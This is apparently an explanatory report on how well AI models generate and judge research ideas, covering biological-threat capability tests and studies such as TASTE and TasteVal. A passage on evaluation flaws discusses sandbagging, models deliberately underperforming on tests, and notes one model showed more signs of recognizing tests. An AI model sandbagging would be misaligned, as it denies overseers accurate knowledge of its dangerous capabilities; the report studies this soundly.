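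In EUREKA-Bench, another of OpenAI's tests, a model has to invent and build new methods for predicting biological properties, such as a protein's stability. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on results the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately, to distinguish an accurate textbook method from an original one that fails. OpenAI is looking for methods that are both accurate and original. It uses this harmless work as a proxy for the open-ended creativity that could lead to threats nobody has anticipated.

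Accuracy can be checked against a correct answer, but someone has to judge how much a method differs from earlier ones to assess its novelty. A good score would also show originality only on problems where the model can check its methods on a computer. It would not show that the model could come up with a good idea for a laboratory experiment that takes months.

Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out with nobody steering it after it started. The model had to design an experiment on harmless organisms, run it in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Recovering from a mistake takes tactical taste, because the model has to recognize that something went wrong and decide what to try next. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

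The most direct evidence about dangerous ideas came from a pilot exercise in which OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with little specialized knowledge might when looking for an idea. Their report found "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

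Anthropic's testers reported a similar weakness in Mythos 5.1, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one model or one group of testers. But OpenAI's experts deliberately used minimal prompts. A well-funded team would keep prompting the model for weeks and tell it much more about the problem, so the exercise mainly shows what a beginner could get from GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference in prompting might also explain why Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5.1 reliable at recombining published work, while OpenAI's experts found GPT-6.2 Astra poor at combining known concepts.

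SecureBio found no sudden change in GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, but lower on a test of highly specialized biological knowledge. It was strong at rebuilding published AI tools for biology from the papers that describe them, and its versions reached between 78 and 107 percent of the original performance. These tests measure knowledge and execution, so a model could do well on them and still have weak research ideas.

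OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, the level below Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the results as slightly worse than before on the tests for High and slightly better on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical but isn't confident about this.

### How reliable is the evidence?

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it thought the conclusion depended too much on subjective judgments by a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that mattered most, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemistry. Their ratings fell at nearly opposite ends of the scale, so replacing one expert could have changed the overall impression.

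*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that Anthropic's tests for CB-2 have shifted from formal measurements to "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones. But the specialists' impressions are hard to replace, because an expert who spends days with a model can notice that it never produces a new idea, and no score on Dyno's problem would show that.

A better objection is that Anthropic has not said what impressions would change its mind. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have put it above. Without an answer, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last and never clearly cross the threshold. He is also not convinced that the current method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

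Several flaws in the tests would make models look weaker than they are. Even the version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed occasionally refused a task or did it badly, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. MCNAIR also suspects that the model had too little computing power to do its best on Dyno's RNA problem. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost, and recommends that Anthropic show how scores change with more computing power.

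Mythos 5.1 had already done very well on that problem, so more compute probably would not have changed the verdict by itself. The concern is more serious for open-ended work. If a model needs many attempts and long reflection to find one good new idea, a specialist who talks with it for a few hours may never see that idea.

Models might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz worries about this with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. Sandbagging would be especially hard to detect in tests of ideas, because a model that withholds a good idea looks the same as a model that doesn't have one.

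Other flaws could make models look more capable than they are. Participants may exaggerate how much they needed the model's help, and specialists may rate plans they worked on too generously. Plans that look sound can also fail in a laboratory. These flaws would not lead Anthropic to miss a dangerous ability, but testing an underpowered or uncooperative model could. Errors that make a model look weak are therefore the most worrying when the verdict is that it is not yet capable enough.

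Outside specialists took part in Anthropic's tests, and Dyno graded the answers to its own problems. But Anthropic has not disclosed any outside review of the biology and chemistry evidence as a whole before the release of Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR found this highly concerning, partly because Anthropic gave METR and others early access to study other risks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release. SecureBio mainly tested knowledge, execution and safeguards, so it could not confirm the two experts' verdict on ideas.

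MCNAIR wants Anthropic to recruit more experts and to let an outside assessor see the unpublished data, ask questions and report publicly, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. It also wants new automated tests aimed at the remaining bottlenecks, because Anthropic had added none for CB-2 since May. Tests that depend on experts are slow to run and may become impractical if developers release stronger models more often.

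## How good are the hypotheses that AI systems propose?

Specialists who tested recent models in biology said the models rarely gave them an idea they did not already have. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the first large comparison of AI and human research ideas, had seemed to find the opposite, because experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than those of other experts.

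The study covered natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, because researchers in that field can test many ideas cheaply. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal on a topic such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. For the same topics, a system built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, generated thousands of rough ideas and ranked them. Another model rewrote every proposal in one style to hide whether a person or the AI system had written it, and 79 researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

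The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. Reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The experts may not have offered their best work. Most came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into halves and compared their verdicts on the best and worst ideas. The halves agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea and hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was.

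### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
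|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas had looked better than they were, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

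Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so both studies provide little evidence about what AI can do now. Their lesson about method is less dated. Scores given before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, so even an expert's rating of an untested idea is a poor guide to how it will turn out.

The 2024 study also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 rough ideas the system generated on each topic were distinct, and later work has repeatedly found the same problem. Repetition makes it harder for a model to compensate for poor taste by proposing more ideas. The battery group that could run 30 tests had a 79 percent chance of success when 5 percent of its candidates worked, but that assumed the candidates were independent. If the 30 candidates are three ideas repeated ten times each, and copies succeed or fail together, the group's chance falls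 to 14 percent.

### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI hypotheses

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) is a far larger study. It started from 121,640 recent preprints (papers that scientists share before peer review). About two thirds were in biology and the rest in medicine, social science and chemistry.

For each paper, an AI model extracted the puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background that revealed those hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 models and asked for new hypotheses. Each author who took part received five of the new hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible, and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was and whether they would want to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

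These ratings are unusually well informed, because few people understand a paper's puzzle better than its author. But nobody tested the hypotheses, and the models were from 2024 and 2025.

Nineteen of the models answered without first reasoning at length. Their hypotheses for any given paper were so similar that Bao and colleagues call these models a "hivemind". Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so a team would gain little variety by switching companies. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, though Bao and colleagues could not reliably say whether they varied as much as people's.

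Even the reasoning models hardly ever proposed a null hypothesis, which is the idea that something has no effect. In the battery laboratory, a null hypothesis might be that replacing a little of one element does not change how well a crystal conducts. Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses either, but every model did so less often, as did AI agents that could search the web.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this tendency from the scientific literature. Journals publish few null results, and much of what laboratories know about dead ends stays in notebooks or people's heads. The tendency reflects a gap in research taste, because someone who suspects a popular explanation is wrong can save a group months of work. However, the study measured what models propose unprompted, and a user who wants null hypotheses can ask for them.

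In deciding which ideas to adopt, the scientists gave an idea's chance of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty or feasibility. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality any lower. The models did worst in social science, where Bao and colleagues think there is less consensus to imitate.

### Can an AI judge replace the scientists?

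Asking thousands of scientists is slow, so many researchers let AI models grade ideas instead. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, on the same scale. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so they accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a middling to good score.

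The models did better when they had to choose the better of two hypotheses, agreeing with the scientist 53 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But their choices often changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, an AI system that gives each idea a score meant to reflect what people prefer. They started with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and showed it pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that the scientist preferred A:

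P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 73 percent if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the scientists' preferences. An extra term pushes two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were far apart.

The version trained on biology matched the scientist's preference on pairs it had not seen 69 percent of the time for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for probability of being true. The best existing reward models were close to chance. For comparison, Bao and colleagues looked at more than 26,000 conference submissions and found that two human reviewers agreed 61 percent of the time on which of two papers was better.

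The reward model therefore seems to agree with scientists about as often as they agree with one another, but the comparison is loose because conference reviewers were judging finished papers, while the reward model was predicting how one author would rank AI hypotheses about their own work. Its accuracy also varied by field. A single version trained on all fields was only 57 percent accurate for feasibility in biology, and a version trained only on chemistry, the field with the fewest preprints, was 48 percent accurate, slightly worse than chance. The model also learned to predict scientists' opinions, which Si and colleagues had found to be a weak guide to results.

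### Do models propose what researchers go on to do?

In IdeaTaste's main test, AI agents running on six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They could search the literature of four areas of computer science, but only up to the end of 2025. Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026, rather than asking for opinions.

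A language model first summarizes every paper and proposal under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model judges which of the paper's five parts at least one of them matches. Unusual matches earn more credit. If p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on a given part, that part has the weight:

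w = −log₂ p

In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, 42.6 percent of papers share a motivation with another paper, so the weight w for motivation is 1.23. Only 4.0 percent share an approach, so w for approach is 4.65. Anticipating a paper's approach therefore earns almost four times as much credit as anticipating its motivation. A paper's score is the weighted share of its parts that the proposals matched, and a model's score is the average over all papers.

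Human papers also score low against one another, because researchers seldom take the same approach to a problem. Their scores range from 10.5 to 13.9 percent depending on the area, and Zhong and colleagues call this the human level. The models averaged 18 percent of that level, or roughly 2 percent in absolute terms. They did a little better at citing the same literature, reaching 26 percent of the human level.

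The table gives the percentage of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match on each part. It covers two of the models, using the results from when Zhong and colleagues assigned each agent a topic.

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Motivation | 42.6 | 20.3 | 3.0 |
| Approach | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
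| Research plan | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

Both models fell furthest behind on approaches and plans, and found broad directions much more easily. In research on automating science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that had assigned topics and could read each other's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that human researchers worked with. But they covered only about half of the ways people combined a task with a method, and their proposals still rarely matched a specific paper. For example, a proposal might correctly include fireproof batteries and computer simulation but not the right material to simulate.

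The comparison may favour the human papers. Each group of AI agents wrote only 300 proposals, while a human paper could find its match among thousands of others. When Zhong and colleagues had two models generate up to 17 times as many proposals, the scores still levelled off well below the human level. Researchers working in 2026 could also read each other's new papers and react to the same events, which the agents could not do. This advantage is harder to remove, and it must explain some of the similarity among the human papers.

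### What each measure rewards

All these studies need a ground truth to score hypotheses against, and the choice of ground truth affects which ideas look good. Scientists' ratings favor familiar ideas. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists rated hypotheses that more closely resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and probable, and were more willing to adopt them. Some of this may be sound judgment, since the scientists presumably had good reasons for their own hypotheses, but it still puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage.

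People's opinions of an idea also change over time. The 2025 study *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* measured how participants' standards shifted by having them rate one unchanged idea in two separate rounds.

Scoring ideas by how well they match later papers rewards the ability to predict which ideas will become fashionable. Zhong and colleagues accept that a close match does not make an idea good, and their results support this. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest ratings.

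Citations also reward popularity, and can conflict with what experts find interesting. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) asked 110 research group leaders to rate 4,451 AI-generated ideas. The leaders found ideas built on concepts with high predicted citations slightly less interesting than ideas built on random concepts, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

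An original idea could score poorly on all of these measures even if it reflected excellent research taste. Suppose that in 2025 a model proposes a battery material that nobody takes seriously until 2030, when it turns out to work. Scientists in 2025 would probably call the idea novel but unlikely to work, and they care more about likelihood than novelty. No paper from 2026 would match it, and it would collect no citations for years.

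Hidden originality is unlikely to explain most of the poor results so far, because some of them, such as how often a model repeats itself, can be measured without judging which ideas are right. An unusually original model should not produce 20 versions of each idea or propose nearly the same hypotheses as competing models.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the proposals that matched no human paper were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals that matched a paper scored 15 points below the human papers, and those that matched none scored 26 points below. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker rather than ahead of their time.

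That conclusion is plausible but not well established. The human authors had already tried their ideas and thought the results worth releasing, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. The reviewers also labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the comparison was only partly blind. And they were again judging how promising an idea looked to someone in the field, which would put an original idea at a disadvantage.

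The problem could become more serious as models improve. If a future model had good ideas that its field had not considered, tests based on agreement might show no progress or even a decline. Evaluators could then miss the ability that matters most for novel weapons. Carrying out the ideas is a much better test, although even Si and colleagues relied on reviewers to score the results, and their three-month limit would exclude any idea whose value takes years to become clear.

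### Do newer models have better ideas?

Newer models score higher on most tests of ideas. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose training data ended between 2023 and 2026, asking them for hypotheses in 40 subfields of science. For each year later that the training data ended, average scores rose by about half a point out of 10 when the models received a fixed reading list, and by more than a full point when they could search the literature themselves.

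Searching made the hypotheses clearer, more specific and more feasible, but not measurably more original. The strongest models gained most from searching, and the weakest did worse with it than with a reading list. Three AI models scored the hypotheses, so Bao and colleagues' findings about automated judges are a reason for caution. Mo and colleagues required these judges to check each idea against earlier papers, which should make them more reliable on novelty than judges working from memory.

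Human experts have seen less difference. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts choose between ideas from different models, GPT-5.1 and two Claude 4.5 models were among the leaders. But Gu and Krenn later added a small blind comparison of ideas from PhD students, GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.2. Six group leaders gave them average ratings of 2.47, 2.50 and 2.58 out of 5, too close to tell apart. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the result is better evidence of a lack of progress between the two models than of how either compares with a good scientist.

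Models from 2026 still propose a narrow range of ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with those that nine models proposed when given the earlier work each paper had built on. Only 12 percent of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas. Human researchers more often explained a puzzling result, exposed a failure or found a way to measure something.

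The set-up probably exaggerates this difference. Chen and colleagues gave the models a handful of papers and asked for gaps across them, which encourages answers that combine the papers. But the models' preference for combining existing work is consistent with what Anthropic's testers found in biology.

The strongest evidence on recent frontier models comes from Kanke's October 2026 study, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Six models read seven new papers about language models and proposed 415 small experiments, and AI agents then tried to run every one. A panel of AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. This is a respectable share, especially since the judges could see the results. Yet 44 percent of the proposals also appeared on lists of obvious next steps that the models wrote after reading only the original paper, and about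 5 percent opened a new direction.

The judges thought that 42 of GPT-6 Astra's 70 experiments went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, compared with 7 of 70 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, matched GPT-6 Astra. It is therefore no longer safe to say that AI models in general propose only obvious ideas, at least in a field where experiments are cheap and the models know the literature well. But the judges more often recommended a larger follow-up study for experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the less obvious ideas were not necessarily the ones most worth pursuing.

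## Can models tell in advance which ideas will work?

A model that produces a few good ideas among many bad ones is useful only to someone who can tell which are good. Researchers usually measure that ability with a pairwise test. They ask a judge, either a person or a model, which of two proposals is better, then compare the answer with a ground truth. Random guessing gets about half the pairs right.

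An AI judge that gives almost every idea 7 out of 10 still has to choose when it sees two side by side. But models often favor a proposal because of where it appears, so careful studies ask about each pair in both orders. Small tests are also noisy. If a judge has probability a of being right on each of n independent pairs, its score has a standard error of

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

The score of someone who guesses on 100 pairs has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 95 percent of the time it will fall between about 40 and 60 percent.

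The meaning of a good score depends on the ground truth. Sometimes researchers can try both ideas and measure which performs better. But researchers can't quickly measure which of two AI safety projects matters more, so for questions like that they rely on expert opinion.

### Predicting measured results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict which of two AI research ideas will perform better. An AI model extracted methods and results from conference papers and paired methods compared in the same paper. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's tests. College students checked 1,585 of these pairs against the original papers. Every pair included at least one idea published after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the study's main model.

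Ordinary models picked the winning idea from a pair about 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. GPT-4.1 got 52 percent even with an agent that searched earlier papers. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 older pairs, telling it only which idea had won, and its accuracy rose to 77 percent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 percent, which suggests that the pairs contain no simple pattern that any model could learn.

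The ordinary models may have predicted better than their scores suggest. If a model changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places, the pair counted as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25 percent rather than 50. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on about 65 percent of the rest.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing to judge 45 difficult pairs from their own areas, with five experts per pair.

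| Judge | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The row for the best experts overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs. The system still beat them, but only by two pairs, which could easily be luck. The study gives stronger evidence that experts find it hard to predict which idea will work than that the system outperforms a good expert. But the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than most people would take before committing months to a project.

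The experts showed little sign of sharing a view, even a mistaken one. On average, they agreed with their own panel's majority 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for five people tossing coins.

A model could score well on pairs like these without understanding the ideas. For example, it could pick the newer idea, since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system favor them either. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On pairs where a shortcut would have picked the wrong idea, the system still averaged 68.5 percent accuracy. It somewhat favored complex and specialized ideas, and Wen and colleagues could not rule out other shortcuts.

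The most demanding test used 35 unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' comparison of AI and human research ideas, all of which researchers had already carried out. The trained system had to predict whether each idea would beat an existing method. Excluding ties, it got 21 of 33 predictions right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new ideas won. If two thirds of them had failed, always picking the existing method would have scored 67 percent.

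These models are old, but there is some evidence on newer ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could predict which of two language-model training runs would end with a lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The runs in each pair differed by a single change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could see the first fifth of both runs, which makes the task easier than judging an idea before anyone has tried it.

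Given the settings and a description of the change, both models beat the rule that whichever run is ahead will stay ahead. They did so in all six groups of runs, excluding pairs that differed in learning rate (the step size of each training update). GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage came entirely from changes to the code, where a simple rule also worked. Opus 5 also correctly ordered about three quarters of the pairs that differed in how the learning rate fell at the end.

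In the study, Opus 5's score also depended on the form of the question. It scored 0.94 out of 1 on 39 pairs when it compared two runs directly, but 0.62 on the same pairs when the researchers worked out the order from its separate forecasts for each run.

### How useful is an imperfect judge?

A judge that is right 64 percent of the time is not much help in choosing between two ideas. If exactly one of them works, a group that tests the judge's pick first needs 1.36 tests on average, compared with 1.5 if it chooses at random.

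The same judge is much more useful when there are many candidates. Suppose that the candidates' true quality and the judge's impressions of it both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ between them. The judge then puts a random pair in the right order with probability

a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 64.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and an accuracy of 77 percent to about 0.75.

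Suppose the battery group has 1,000 candidate materials, of which the best 10 would work, and money for 30 tests. If it picks at random, 1 percent of its tests will succeed on average, and it will probably find no good materials. If it tests the 30 materials that the weaker judge ranks highest, about 7 percent will succeed, and it can expect to find two good ones. With the stronger judge, about 19 percent will succeed, and it can expect to find between five and six.

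A real judge would probably do worse than the one in this example, because its mistakes may be concentrated among unusual ideas or those that look best. But the example shows why a seemingly mediocre score at comparing pairs of ideas could still matter for dangerous research, where one success may be enough.

### Predicting what experts prefer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured whether models agree with experienced researchers about which AI safety proposals are better. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team kept the best questions and added some of its own, for a total of 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals in response.

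Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the proposals. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers' first opinions matched their colleagues' 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from the other pair reached 68 percent when someone was strongly confident, but stayed near chance when they were less sure.

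Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The higher score went to the same proposal 77 percent of the time. Agreement was 83 percent when they used only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

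The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. The others ranged down to about 41 percent, and none was clearly better or worse than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE, so the models' progress in other areas has not carried over to this test. But with 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so TASTE cannot reliably rank the models.

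Some of the failures occurred because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, even though their instructions, like the researchers', said not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised models' scores by 17 points. A developer might be able to fix this habit fairly easily.

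Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often learned crude patterns from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Did anyone have enough time?

Critics of TASTE objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. The researchers had an average of ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The models wrote fairly little reasoning and could not search the web, so they could not check whether someone had already tried an idea.

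Another objection was that only the people could discuss their judgments. Before they talked, the researchers had agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so TASTE does not show that a researcher working alone would beat a model. One of the test's creators replied that letting a model reason for longer is a fairer way to give it more thought than having copies of it hold a discussion, but he accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

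More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 percent at the highest. But of the five models Baig and colleagues tested this way, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing proposals and at scoring them one at a time. So a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain most of the poor scores, though a lack of search tools might. Searching could help people too, since 9 percent of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them didn't know about earlier work.

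Selecting the clearest cases makes people look more reliable than they are across all 135 proposals. It also makes the models' failure more informative, because these were the pairs that experts found easiest.

### Why citations are a poor substitute

Researchers can avoid the cost of experiments or experts by using citations instead. The 2025 study *TastyBench* took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. Models compared summaries of the papers in pairs, and the team combined the models' choices into a second ranking using Elo, the rating system for chess players.

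Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly. It made little difference to tell them that citations were the only goal or to give them longer summaries of 25 of the papers. The team concluded that these models did not have superhuman research taste, but did not say they were worse than people, because it had no human scores to compare them with.

Even a judge with excellent taste might fail this test, because a summary of an idea does not show how famous its authors were or how much computing power they had. The team also found that its measure correlated closely with a paper's total citations, so it may have measured popularity more than sudden effects on the field. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test could not show whether a model would recognize an idea that fails.

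### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Predicting an experiment and predicting an expert's preference can require different answers. Let q be the share of pairs on which experts prefer the idea that works better, and a the model's accuracy at predicting which one does. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model agrees with the experts when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

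In Wen and colleagues' study, the expert majority was right on 49 percent of pairs, so q = 0.49. A perfect model (a = 1) would have agreed with those experts 49 percent of the time, so it would have scored about the same as random guessing on a test that used their opinions as the answer key.

Experts also weigh things that experiments don't measure, such as how much a project matters. About a fifth of the disagreements in TASTE were over how to value a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of being completed. Nearly a quarter were over factual expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle many of those.

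Models can also learn more easily from measured results than from experts' preferences. Wen and colleagues could collect thousands of results from published papers, while Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers and many hours to produce 92 reliable comparisons. Bao and colleagues did train a small model to predict scientists' opinions of hypotheses, so models can learn experts' preferences to some extent.

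Recent models fit this pattern. Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but did well at predicting training runs. Opus 4.8 was also near chance on TASTE. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to run automated researchers, whose best methods for reducing measurable failures such as deception still beat those of 28 experienced people. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 5.5 outperformed their best human attempts at choosing experiments. In these last two cases, the models could run experiments and learn from the results, so they did not have to judge an idea in advance.

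Someone trying to cause harm needs an idea that works, so dangerous research mainly requires the ability to predict measured results. A low score on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that a model could not help such a person. The safety proposals in TASTE are also far removed from laboratory work.

Success at predicting the results of AI experiments may not carry over to biology either. Wen and colleagues trained their system on thousands of published comparisons, many of them on standard tests, and no such record would exist for a novel weapon. Their system also chose between methods that somebody had already thought worth trying. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner describes, is more relevant because its questions are about real biology experiments, but it is small.

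Developers should also be careful about treating a model's score before extra training as its limit. A developer testing GPT-4.1 at that stage would have concluded that it could not predict which AI ideas work, but training on 6,000 examples raised its score to 77 percent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models, which are cheaper to adapt. A well-funded team with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) could try the same in another field, if it could find enough results to train on.

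## How well do models choose experiments and research questions?

Researchers usually use the result of one experiment to choose the next, rather than picking the better of two finished proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal, published in October 2026, to measure how well AI models do this when someone else has chosen the problem.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal consists of eight tasks in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance, but they published one that they decided not to use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about five billion, in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text in each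 language. The pool has about 120 times as much Chinese as Zulu, but the two languages count equally toward the score. The researcher must therefore decide how much Zulu to include, and whether repeating it helps more than adding new text in another language.

The tested model describes an experiment in words instead of writing code, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports what happened. The tested model reads the report and proposes the next experiment. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the coding agent, and another rejects reports that interpret the results or suggest what to do next. Because every tested model uses the same coding agent, differences in score should come mainly from which experiments the models choose and what they conclude from them.

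An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Only hours when the chip is busy count toward the 40, so the time a model spends thinking between experiments is limited only by the 120 hours.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience in the subject of their task and paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. The experts then directed the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Most models made six attempts at each task, and all six counted, so the test compares a model's average performance with the best attempt by a few experts.

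Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do all the work itself to check whether dividing it between two agents had held the models back. Its efficiency hardly changed.

### The compute multiplier

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental computing a researcher needs than an expert to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

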